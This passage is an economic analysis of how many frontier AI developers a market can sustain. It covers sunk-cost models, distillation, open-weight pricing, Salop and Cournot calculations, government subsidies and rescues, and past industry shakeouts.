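| Price buyers would pay for a model that cost ten times as much | γ | Most firms in a very large market |
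|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2 times as much | 3.3 | 3 |
| 1.5 times as much | 5.7 | 4 |
| 1.25 times as much | 10.3 | 7 |

Scaling laws relate the computing power used to train a model to its performance, usually measured by how well it predicts text. They do not show how much an improvement is worth to users. A slightly better prediction score could be worth nothing to a person who wants a recipe, but a great deal to a company whose software agent can now finish a job it could not complete before.

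Amodei describes the returns to computing power as log-linear, meaning that each doubling adds about the same amount of improvement. If each doubling also added about the same amount to what buyers would pay, γ would rise as models got better, and the market could hold more and more developers. For example, if a tenfold increase in spending added $10 of value, that would be a 50 percent gain for a model worth $20 (γ = 5.7) and a 10 percent gain for one worth $100 (γ = 24). But γ could fall if customers pay far more for a model that can do a week of skilled work than for one that can do an hour.

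There are other reasons not to calculate γ from computing power alone. A developer's sunk costs include salaries, data and failed experiments. Some of a model's quality also comes from letting it work longer on each question, which is a running cost. Polo notes that this kind of limit on the number of firms holds only if the cost of quality is mostly fixed.

Estimating γ from developers' spending doesn't help much either. In Amodei's example of a settled industry, training takes a third of revenue, which implies a γ of 2.67 in a market with three firms. His example of a growing company, with $4 billion in revenue and $10 billion in training spending, implies a γ of 0.36, which is too low for even two firms to break even. The growing company is investing to win next year's larger market, but Sutton's model doesn't include future years.

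Leaks between developers would raise the limit on the number of firms. In Senyuta and Žigić's model, each firm can receive part of its rivals' quality improvements free, for example when staff change jobs or engineers take a product apart. With γ at 2.67, their equation gives four firms instead of three if 20 percent of each improvement leaks, and seven if 30 percent does. Above 43 percent, the limit disappears. Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that very few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods, which suggests that the leaks are large. But Senyuta and Žigić find that firms may respond to larger leaks by paying to protect their research, which brings the limit back. Developers can protect theirs by publishing less and by stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

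### Buyers who want more than one supplier

Customers also have reasons to keep several developers in business. CNAS reports that companies throughout the AI industry worry about depending on too few suppliers. A business that can move its work to another model is harder to overcharge and can keep operating when one service fails.

Some buyers also get better results by combining models. In *Markets for Models* (2025), buyers purchase predictions from several firms to reduce errors, and the value of one more model depends on how many they already have. If the models' errors are random and unrelated to each other, averaging two models halves the variance of the error, a standard measure of its size. A third model removes another sixth of the original variance, and a fourth only a twelfth. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay for two or three suppliers but little reason to pay for ten.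 The benefit is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when developers train them on similar data.

Cloud companies help smaller developers reach these buyers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic put its Claude Haiku 5.5 model on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and its rival Google in October 2026. A cloud company that offered only one developer's models would lose customers who preferred another's and would be in a weak position when renewing its contract with that developer.

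These motives would support a second or third developer only if buyers spent money with it. A customer can often get a lower price from its main supplier by threatening to leave, which earns the rival nothing. Every customer benefits from the rival's presence but would prefer that others paid for it. Cloud companies are more dependable backers because each is large enough to gain from keeping a developer in business even if it has to fund the developer alone.

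### Whether prices can cover the cost of training

A handful of developers could still fail to earn back their sunk costs if they compete on price instead of quantity (Bertrand competition), because this would push prices down to running costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches the same result for model providers in a frictionless market. Amodei's claim that three firms acting independently would keep positive margins therefore holds only if their products differ or they cannot expand quickly.

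Amodei thinks models differ more than cloud services do. He says Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone who asks a few questions a day may never notice differences that matter a great deal to a software company. But cloud computing is a weak precedent, because switching models can be much easier than moving a company's data and programs from one cloud to another. That move is slow and expensive, which protects cloud providers' margins even when their services are alike.

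Differentiation also weakens the case that only a few firms will remain. Polo finds, across a wide range of models, that softer price competition makes room for more firms. If customers' tastes vary enough to protect the margins of three developers, they may also protect those of a fourth and a fifth.

Scarce computing power is a better reason to expect a handful of firms to remain. A developer that cuts its price gains little if it has no spare chips to serve new customers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) includes a scenario in which models are as interchangeable as crude oil but so expensive to produce that only companies the size of Exxon can take part. Prices in such a market could stay above running costs for years if capacity were limited. The danger would come after a building boom, when several developers had more chips than their customers needed and each could serve the others' customers.

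The remaining developers could also avoid price wars by cooperating, openly or not. If *n* identical firms hold the price at the monopoly level, each gets 1/n of the profit in every period. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. Polo shows that the arrangement can last if

n ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where δ is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. If δ is 0.75, up to four firms can cooperate, and if it is 0.5, only two can. A developer that might fall behind next year has good reason to take its profit now, so δ may be low in AI. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, also doubts that developers could cooperate as oil-exporting countries do, since Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of it and technology executives are used to competing fiercely.

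An agreement to slow AI development could limit competition without fixing prices. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging an illegal deal to do so. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and capital. A slower pace would reduce the cost of staying at the frontier, and in Cournot's formula, lower costs leave room for more firms. A slowdown would therefore protect the existing handful only if it also stopped smaller developers from catching up. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones and that a freeze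 that preserved that gap would make it hard to compete.

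## The case that many developers will survive

Being six months behind the leaders matters less if new capabilities soon become much cheaper to reproduce. People who expect many developers to survive think this will keep happening, because knowledge leaks out of the leading labs and costs less to use each year. Graylin (2026), in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, compares frontier models to supercars and argues that most of the economy will run on cheaper models.

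### What followers learn from leaders

Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, and five years later it was earning more than OpenAI. Most such startups will not do as well. In *AI Market Clarity*, Gil thinks that newer companies led by well-known researchers, such as Thinking Machines and SSI, may develop new approaches or keep raising money, but may also be acquired.

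Some knowledge does not spread between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied. Yet developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the computing power they needed to reach the same capability. This gap is evidence against Dwarkesh Patel's view that new AI methods spread unusually fast.

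Followers can also learn from a leader's product. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from research into industry. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though the major American developers forbid customers to use it to train competing models. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

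Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic named, had already denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. Safeguards against distillation seem to be improving. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans said they had helped to delay the company's next flagship model.

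*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyses how distillation affects a market with one leader and one rival. The leader sells a model of quality q₁ at price p₁, and the rival distils it into a model of lower quality q₂, which it sells at p₂. Each user has a sensitivity to quality, s, and picks the model with the larger value of sq − p, or neither if both values are negative.

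In one of their examples, the leader's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.6, the rival's has a quality of 0.5 and a price of 0.15, and users' sensitivity to quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without the rival, the leader serves the 40 percent of users whose sensitivity is above 0.6. With the rival, it keeps only the most sensitive 10 percent. The rival serves 60 percent, half of whom previously bought nothing. The leader's revenue from users falls by three-quarters, and users' combined gain rises by 56 percent.

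But the leader can distil its own model too. If it releases a small model as good as the rival's at a slightly lower price, it takes all the rival's customers. In the example, this is profitable because releasing the small model costs about a ninth of the revenue it brings in. If distillation can be detected, a large enough fine could also stop it, but the leader could then charge a monopoly price again. Distillation therefore leads more reliably to cheap models than to additional companies.

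### The falling cost of catching up

Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, falling by a factor of about 2.7 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much higher figure by comparing models' training with their scores on a capability index. Its method would also count gains from distillation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of using a model with a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

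Small developers may benefit less from efficiency gains than the averages suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability* breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on training at large scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even a company whose computing power grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage in capability. Models learn by predicting text, and those predictions can only get so accurate. Suppose the lowest possible error is 100, the leader is at 103 and a follower is at 110. Once better chips and methods bring the follower down to 104, it can't be more than 4 behind, however much the leader spends.

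The weak point is again that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to a model's value to its users. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), by the same researchers, returns to the question of whether the gap between expensive proprietary models and cheaper open ones will shrink or widen. It points out that models also do better on benchmark tasks when they can reason for longer.

User ratings show convergence. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines LM Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader, close enough to win about 36 percent of comparisons against it, rose 2.4-fold. Developers also improved most where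 they were weakest. When a developer trailed by 10 more points in one category than in another, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more in that category. However, these ratings mostly reflect the requests people bring to a chatbot, and differences between models may disappear on those requests first.

### How open-weight models limit prices

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so companies that host the same one compete with each other and its price stays close to the cost of running it. That price limits what closed developers can charge. In Sen and colleagues' notation, a customer buys the better, closed model only if

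p₁ ≤ p₂ + s(q₁ − q₂).

If the open model costs $1 for a given amount of work and the closed model's better answers are worth another $5 to the customer, the closed developer can charge up to $6. If the difference in quality halves, the limit falls to $3.50.

The limit still allowed large price differences in 2026. Graylin reports that DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) generated by its V4 Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, over 34 times as much. He still expects "good-enough" models to win most of the market, and thinks closed developers will face rising training costs and falling prices. He is probably right about tasks such as summarising documents or planning a trip. But a company whose agents fail less often with the expensive model could keep paying for it for years.

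An open-weight developer can hold down its rivals' prices without earning much itself. DeepSeek probably receives little of what customers spend on its models, so it needs another reason to keep releasing them. Alibaba has a commercial reason to release its Qwen models, because it sells hosting for them through its own cloud. Graylin describes open release as Chinese industrial policy, which would mean that the survival of some open developers depends partly on government decisions.

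### When a developer opens its model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* treats openness as a matter of degree, from good documentation to downloadable weights, and examines how much openness is profitable. A developer sells access to its model to a company that builds an application. The more open the model is, the more cheaply the company can adapt it and the more the company uses it. A rival developer enters in the second period, and much of what the first developer made public also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

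Experience pulls the other way. While using the first model, the customer learns how to get good results from it, and this knowledge doesn't carry over to the rival's. If η is the model's openness, Q is how much work the customer has put into adapting it and k is how much that experience helps, the customer stays when

kQ ≥ η.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, openness can be anything up to 1.5, and the developer charges a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5. Its best choice depends on k:

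| Value of experience, k | Openness | First-period fee | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 (full) | 2.5 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.5 | Yes |

When experience matters little, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer opens its model fully and earns what it can before the rival arrives. The paper calls this strategy Harvest. When experience is somewhat more valuable, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder (Defend). When it is more valuable still, the developer cuts its fee to encourage heavy use, and the resulting experience helps keep the customer, so the developer can open the model again (Dominate). An open model can therefore mean that the developer expects to lose its customers or is confident of keeping them.

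A law requiring full openness could backfire in the third case. The developer would lose the customer later regardless, so it would have no reason to keep its fee low and would charge 2.5 from the start. The paper calls this an openness trap if the harm from the higher fee exceeds the benefit of easier switching.

The model holds capability fixed and, in its main version, assumes that a rival will arrive. It can explain why a developer would help or hinder that rival, but it cannot predict how many rivals there will be. The supply of open models also depends on commercial decisions that can change quickly. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but did not release those of Muse Spark in 2026, while OpenAI has added open-weight models to its closed ones.

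### Who pays for training

If followers catch up completely, models become interchangeable and developers compete on price alone (commoditisation). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this "highly plausible", at least for today's abilities. Commoditisation could harm the developers who caused it.

In Bertrand competition, firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price falls to their running costs, which leaves nothing to pay for training. *Bertrand Menu Competition* (2025) notes that two firms are enough to produce this result if their unit costs are constant. Any further developer would only add training costs that customers' payments would not cover.

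*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) notes that real firms often charge well above their running costs. Differences between their products keep prices high for longer than chip shortages do.

How many firms can such differences support? In a model that the economist Steven Salop published in 1979, customers' tastes lie around a circle and *n* firms are spaced evenly along it. A customer who buys from a firm at some distance from their own taste loses *t* per unit of distance. If a firm charges *p* while its neighbours charge *p′*, its share of the customers is 1/n + (p′ − p)/t. Its best price, when every firm reasons the same way, is t/n above its unit cost. With T standing for *t* multiplied by the number of customers, each firm earns T/n² before its fixed cost F, so the free-entry number is

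n = √(T/F), rounded down.

T measures how much customers as a group care about the differences between models. If T falls by three quarters, the number of developers halves. Commoditisation by itself therefore reduces the number of developers, and only cheaper training (a lower F) raises it.

Raman and colleagues found that some differences between models persist. Cohere, for instance, consistently did better at creative writing than its overall strength would predict. But developers' specialisation has declined from its peak, which suggests that T per customer may be falling, at least for chatbots.

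### Gahntz's four scenarios

Gahntz builds four scenarios for the AI market from nearly the same two variables: how interchangeable models become and how much capital a competitive one requires. He describes the number of developers only in words, so the last column of the table calculates it from Salop's formula with illustrative values. T is $100 billion a year where models are largely interchangeable and $400 billion where they are not. F is $1 billion a year where capital needs are low and $25 billion where they are high.

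| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Developers, according to Gahntz | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | More companies catch up with the frontier | 10 |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Only a few, each on the scale of Exxon | 2 |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Many frontiers, each in its own niche | 20 |
| Big AI | No | High | An oligopoly of very large companies | 4 |

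Generic AI, the scenario closest to Graylin's forecast, resembles the market for drugs whose patents have expired. Brent Crude AI is the main challenge to the view that commoditisation will produce many developers, because its models are just as interchangeable but few companies can afford to make them. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) similarly argues that as models become more alike, computing capacity, distribution and access to finance matter more than small improvements in intelligence, and that only firms that can sustain massive investment will be able to compete.

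In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, general-purpose models become largely interchangeable, and the lasting advantages come from proprietary data and close ties to particular industries. This scenario has room for the most developers, though many of the survivors might not be frontier developers. Buyers might also still have few choices within a given field. For example, a hospital choosing a medical model might find only one or two worth buying.

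Gahntz thinks that only the Big AI scenario would justify what investors are paying for frontier labs, and that suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. If investors are wrong about which scenario they are in, the market could crash before moving to the next one. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could then absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first. Many developers of cheap models might not survive such a crash, even though the models themselves would.

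### Surviving behind the frontier

A developer can stay in business without staying at the frontier, and trailing the frontier costs much less. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, which implies that the price of a unit of computing power falls by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If better methods also cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2.7 each year, matching the best model of a year ago costs 1/(3.5 × 1.4 × 2.7), or about a thirteenth, of what the leader spends on training today, and matching the best model of six months ago costs a little over a quarter.

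A discount that large could support many followers, but staying a constant distance behind the leader still requires a budget that grows 3.5-fold every year. A developer with a fixed budget would fall roughly six months further behind each year, even though its models kept improving. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and they assume the follower learns the leader's methods. With the 60-fold estimate of progress, followers would fare much better.

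*Is there "Secret Sauce"* reaches a similar conclusion from its own data. The computing power needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while lasting leadership at the frontier appears unlikely without rapidly growing access to chips. A strong follower that lost access to computing power could quickly fall behind. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, for example, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. It could still sell its existing models to customers who did not need the newest ones.

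## The case that governments will decide the number

Moonshot's access to overseas chips depends on officials in Washington, however well its models sell. Some people expect governments to gain this kind of power over every frontier developer and use it to decide which ones last. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments have already begun to nationalise AI, loosely speaking, through share purchases, subsidies, contracts, control over computing power and export limits. In Kalash's view, no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI.

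This view leads to very different numbers depending on how many developers each government supports. If the United States and China each keep several of their own in business, the world could still have about eleven in 2030, even if most of them lose money. If each country backs only one, there could be two, plus any that Europe, India or the Gulf states pay for.

### Several champions or one

A government that mainly wants export earnings has good reason to back only one developer. Two national champions would each pay for training, and they would drive down prices by competing for the same foreign customers.

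Security gives governments a reason to back more than one developer. Suppose each developer has a 60 percent chance of producing a good enough model in the next generation, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent with two developers and 94 percent with three. If keeping a developer alive costs $10 billion per generation, a second is worth paying for when a domestic model is worth more than about $42 billion to the country, and a third when it is worth more than about $104 billion. But backing several developers offers no protection against a single event that would stop them all at once, such as losing access to foreign chips.

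China appears to be supporting several frontier AI developers. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks the state's planned investment in DeepSeek is meant to fit its models more closely to Chinese chips, so that people who use the models also create demand for the chips. She considers it naive to see the investment as simple support for a national champion. A government that wants to increase demand for Chinese chips has little reason to let DeepSeek's rivals fail, since they could create demand for the same chips.

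The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) also predicts that China will steer its developers instead of seizing them. Beijing already influences them through procurement, computing power and registration rules, and a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs. The essay predicts that American labs will remain private but become more like defence contractors, doing classified work and giving the government priority in a crisis. A customer as large as the US government could keep several labs in business by splitting its orders among them, or favour one by giving it the largest contracts.

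A Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) paper argues that the US government should build its own AI capacity and regulate private companies somewhat like public utilities, rather than rely on unregulated national champions. A government that could train its own models would have less need to rescue a private developer.

### Subsidies that move profit between countries

Governments may also support developers to win profits from other countries. The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer worked out in the early 1980s how this could be profitable. *Strategic trade policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) illustrates the idea with two aircraft makers, Airbus and Boeing, that sell only to a third country. If one enters the market alone, it earns 50. If both enter, each loses 5.

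Suppose Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6 if it enters. Airbus then makes a profit of 1 even if Boeing enters too, so it enters whatever Boeing does. Boeing would lose 5 by following, so it stays out. Airbus earns 56, and Europe gains 50 after paying the subsidy. The small subsidy decides which firm enters, but only if Boeing believes that Europe will pay it. A grant that the next government could cancel might achieve nothing.

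If the United States promises Boeing the same subsidy, both firms enter. Each makes a profit of 1, and each country loses 5 after paying for the subsidy. The market therefore has one firm when one government offers support and two when both do. The second outcome is a small-scale version of what is forecast, with each power keeping its own champions.

A similar trap can arise when both firms would be profitable without help. In another of Spencer and Brander's examples, each country earns 25 if neither subsidises its exports. If only one does, it earns 35 and the other earns 5. If both do, each earns 10. Each government does better if it subsidises, whatever the other does, yet both would gain from an agreement to stop. Brander and Spencer, in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, therefore call such subsidies "jointly suboptimal".

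A subsidy can also drive out an established rival. In the earlier Cournot market, with S at 100, one exporter from each of two countries and a fixed cost of 8 per firm, each firm earns 11.1 before its fixed cost, so both can stay. If only one government subsidises its exporter, and chooses the rate that is best for its country while both firms remain (2.5 per unit), the foreign firm's earnings fall to 6.25, less than its fixed cost, and it has to leave. If both governments subsidise, the best choice for each is 2 per unit. Each firm then makes a profit of 8 after its fixed cost, but its subsidy also costs 8, so neither country gains anything.

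The model closest to AI is in Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, where governments subsidise research before firms decide how much to do. The subsidy commits the domestic firm to more research, and the foreign firm responds by cutting its own research and exports. An AI developer that expected a rival to get years of free computing power might likewise aim for a smaller market or leave the industry.

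The case for subsidies depends heavily on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that a government may do better to tax its exporter when firms compete by setting prices. The tax leads the exporter to charge more, the foreign rival raises its price in response, and the exporting country earns more overall. A tax can also be better when a country has many exporters, because they already compete away some of the profit the country could earn abroad. In the Cournot example, a country stops gaining from an export subsidy once it has more exporters than its rivals.

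Brander (1995) points out in *Strategic Trade Policy* that a subsidy has no profit to shift if identical firms keep entering until none makes a profit. Few AI developers are profitable in 2026, so a government that subsidises one to capture profits is betting that they will come later. A government that wants a domestic model for its army or intelligence agencies could keep supporting a developer even with no hope of a commercial return. Security is therefore the stronger reason to expect governments to keep developers in business.

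### What the money pays for

The same amount of money can add several developers or none, depending on what it pays for. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

In the Cournot example with S at 100 and a fixed cost of 4, the market has room for four firms. If governments pay half of each firm's fixed cost, the firms pay only 2 each, and the free-entry number becomes

√(100/2) − 1 = 6.07,

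or six firms. A government might do this by supplying half the chips for a fixed-size training run. The subsidy costs 12 in total.

Paying 2 for every unit sold would cost governments more than paying half the fixed costs, and it would keep fewer firms. It would raise S to 144, which leaves room for five firms, and cost 20. Buyers would gain more, though, because sales would rise from 8 units to 10 instead of to about 8.6.

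If only one country pays half of its firms' fixed cost, those firms may take all six places in the market. With six firms, each earns about 2.04 before its fixed cost, which is enough for a subsidized firm that pays 2 but not for a foreign firm that pays 4. The world would then have more developers, but they would be in fewer countries.

Subsidizing more firms may also be a poor use of public money. Polo found that free entry can attract too many firms even without a subsidy. In this example, the combined gains of buyers and firms, minus the cost to taxpayers, fall from 32 with four firms to 25 with six. A government would need another reason to subsidize the extra firms, such as security.

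In Sutton's model, paying a percentage of firms' costs does not increase the number of firms. In the earlier example of a $300 billion market with γ at 2.67, three firms each spend about $33 billion on quality. If governments paid half of every firm's costs, each improvement would cost a firm half as much, so the firm would buy more improvements until it was spending about $67 billion. The government would pay half of that, leaving the firm to pay about $33 billion, the same as before the subsidy. A fourth firm would have to match this higher spending and would still lose money.

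A lump sum, by contrast, gives a firm no reason to spend more on quality, because the firm gets the same amount however much it spends. If four firms share the market, each earns R/16 before its quality spending, where R is what buyers spend, and each spends 18R/(64γ) on quality. With γ at 2.67, each firm earns 6.25 percent of R and spends about 10.5 percent, so it needs a lump sum of about 4.3 percent of R to break even.

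In the $300 billion market, the lump sum is about $13 billion a year for each firm, or $52 billion for all four. The percentage subsidy costs $100 billion and adds no firms. Paying only the newcomer would not be enough, because the three established firms would lose money once it arrived and one of them would leave. The lump sum also has to grow with the market. In a $3 trillion market, each firm would need about $129 billion a year.

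Protection from foreign rivals can increase the number of firms even if governments pay them nothing. The limit of three in Sutton's model applies to each separate market, however large it is. If governments split the $300 billion market into two closed halves, each half would have room for three firms, for a total of six. Each firm would spend about $17 billion on quality instead of $33 billion, so the world would have twice as many developers, but their models would be weaker. American and Chinese developers are only partly separated, since Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad.

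Support for customers can also benefit developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* considers a subsidy for each unit of AI that a business uses. The developer can respond by changing its fee or making its model harder to adapt, which may offset some of the benefit to the business. A programme to help hospitals adopt AI could therefore help pay for a developer's next training run. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that computing subsidies always raise the model provider's profits, but not always those of the companies that build products on the model.

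These calculations assume that developers can buy what the money is meant to pay for. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* notes that limited access to computing power holds back Chinese labs, especially startups. If the supply of advanced chips is fixed, a grant to one lab may only let it outbid another. A government that controlled the chips would then have more influence over the number of developers than one that only handed out money.

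### Which developer gets the help

Targeted support can keep a weak lab in a contest or push it out. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009), in *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games*, give formulas for a Tullock contest between unequal players. If *k* labs compete, V is the prize and C is the sum of their unit costs, their total effort is

V(k − 1)/C,

and a lab with unit cost *c* wins with probability

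1 − c(k − 1)/C.

Suppose two labs have a unit cost of 1 and a third has a unit cost of 3. The third lab stays out, because it can compete only if its unit cost is below the other two labs' unit costs combined. Total effort is then 0.50V. If a government pays half of the third lab's costs, its unit cost falls to 1.5 and it enters with a 14 percent chance of winning. Total effort rises to 0.57V.

This support is expensive for such a small chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100, the third lab spends about 12 and the government adds another 12, so together they spend 24 for a chance worth 14. The country would break even only if winning were worth about 171 to it, or 1.7 times the commercial prize. A government might well value having a domestic lab in front that highly, but its reason would be national advantage rather than financial return.

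Helping a leader can have the opposite effect. The table starts with all three labs competing, at unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.5, and shows two ways to help one of the leaders.

| What the government does | Labs that compete | That leader's chance of winning | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3 | 43% | 0.57V |
| Pays half of one leader's costs | 2 | 67% | 0.67V |
| Makes one leader's effort count double | 2 | 67% | 0.44V |

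If a government pays half of one leader's costs, that leader's unit cost falls to 0.5. The two leaders' unit costs then add up to 1.5, which is no longer above the third lab's unit cost, so the third lab drops out. Total effort still rises because the favoured leader increases its effort so much.

A government could make a leader's effort count double by giving that lab preference for contracts, or data that its rivals cannot use. The third lab leaves for the same reason as before, but total effort now falls because the favoured leader can win with less effort and the other leader has less to gain from trying harder. A government that chose one champion this way could end up with fewer labs and slower progress.

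Franke and colleagues find that an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible should favour weaker players, though not all of them, and keep at least three players in the contest. Fullerton and McAfee's sponsor, by contrast, often did best with only two. The difference comes largely from the cost of entry, which Franke and colleagues leave out. A government that wanted rapid progress would therefore have to weigh the extra effort from a third lab against the cost of bringing it in.

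Governments also have to pick the right lab to support. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that the risk of picking the wrong winner is high while the industry is still young. The record so far supports this warning, since a government that backed the market leader in 2023 would have chosen OpenAI, not Anthropic.

Developers have reasons to mislead a government about their strength. In Brander's formula, the best export subsidy rises as the domestic firm's costs fall, so a firm gains by pretending its costs are lower. Each dollar it takes off its reported unit cost adds 50 cents to the subsidy per unit. If a government instead wants to save struggling labs, a lab can get more help by looking close to failure. Brander describes later work in which a government offers a menu of subsidies and learns a firm's true costs from the one it chooses. That would be harder in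 AI, because the labs themselves are unsure how much their next model will cost or earn.

Treating every developer alike avoids some of these problems. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* (2026), and Sam Altman wants every American developer to contribute the same share to a public fund. The company would give up equity and receive no money, so a donated stake is not a subsidy. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* still objects that public ownership could lead companies to put more effort into pleasing officials and less into pleasing customers.

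### The expectation of rescue

A public stake could also lead investors to expect a rescue, although no one has promised one. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. He developed the idea to explain why socialist economies kept so many loss-making firms going. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) also discusses it in market economies and compares it with other cases in which a decision-maker cannot commit to a future choice.

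Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on a model that doesn't work and needs another $10 billion to finish. The finished model would be worth $15 billion. The whole project loses $5 billion, so no one should have started it. But once the developer has spent the first $10 billion, the government can pay $10 billion for something worth $15 billion, so a rescue makes sense. A developer that foresees this can start the project anyway. The government would be better off if it could rule out a rescue from the beginning, but such a promise is hard to believe when breaking it would gain the government $5 billion.

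The expectation of a rescue can increase both the number of labs and the amount they waste. In the earlier Tullock contest with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five labs entered and spent 80 on the race. If every lab expects the government to refund half of its racing costs when it loses, six labs enter and spend about 128, which is more than the prize. The government pays about 53 of this. Rescue also delays any shakeout, because labs that would otherwise leave can stay for another round.

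If only the largest developer expects a rescue, the expectation works more like aid to a leader. Lenders would charge that developer less interest because they expected the government to repay them, so it could buy computing power more cheaply than its rivals. Zhang recalls that OpenAI's finance chief caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. A guarantee for one company could drive smaller labs out of the market even if the government never paid anything.

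A government can refuse a rescue more credibly when another domestic developer could take over the failed one's customers and staff. If it had three developers, it could let the weakest fail, but with only one it would have to choose between paying for a rescue and depending on foreign models. Backing a single winner saves money on training but softens that winner's budget constraint, and the first rescue could use up the savings.

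## What past industry shakeouts predict

A government that refused to rescue failing AI developers would leave the industry to a process that has thinned out many young industries. Firms rush in, their number peaks, and most then disappear in what economists call a shakeout. Output usually keeps growing and prices keep falling during a shakeout, so weak demand cannot explain it.

In 1982, Michael Gort and Steven Klepper described five stages in the histories of 46 products. At first, a few firms make the product. Many more then enter, until entries and exits roughly balance. The number of firms then falls, and finally settles at a lower level. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended the data to 1991 and found the same stages. A firm's chances of survival depend partly on when it enters the market. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry,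 Exit and Survival of Firms*, studied 25 products and found that survival varied with both the stage of the market and the attributes of the firm.

### Four industries that lost most of their producers

Economists have most closely studied four American shakeouts, in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. The figures for penicillin come from *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* (Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi, 2014), and the rest come mainly from Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*.

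| US industry | Most producers | Producers after the shakeout | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 in 1909 | 9 by 1941 | Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, with over 80% of the market in 1930 |
| Tyres | 278 in 1922 | 43 | Goodyear, Uniroyal, Goodrich and Firestone, with over 70% in 1930 |
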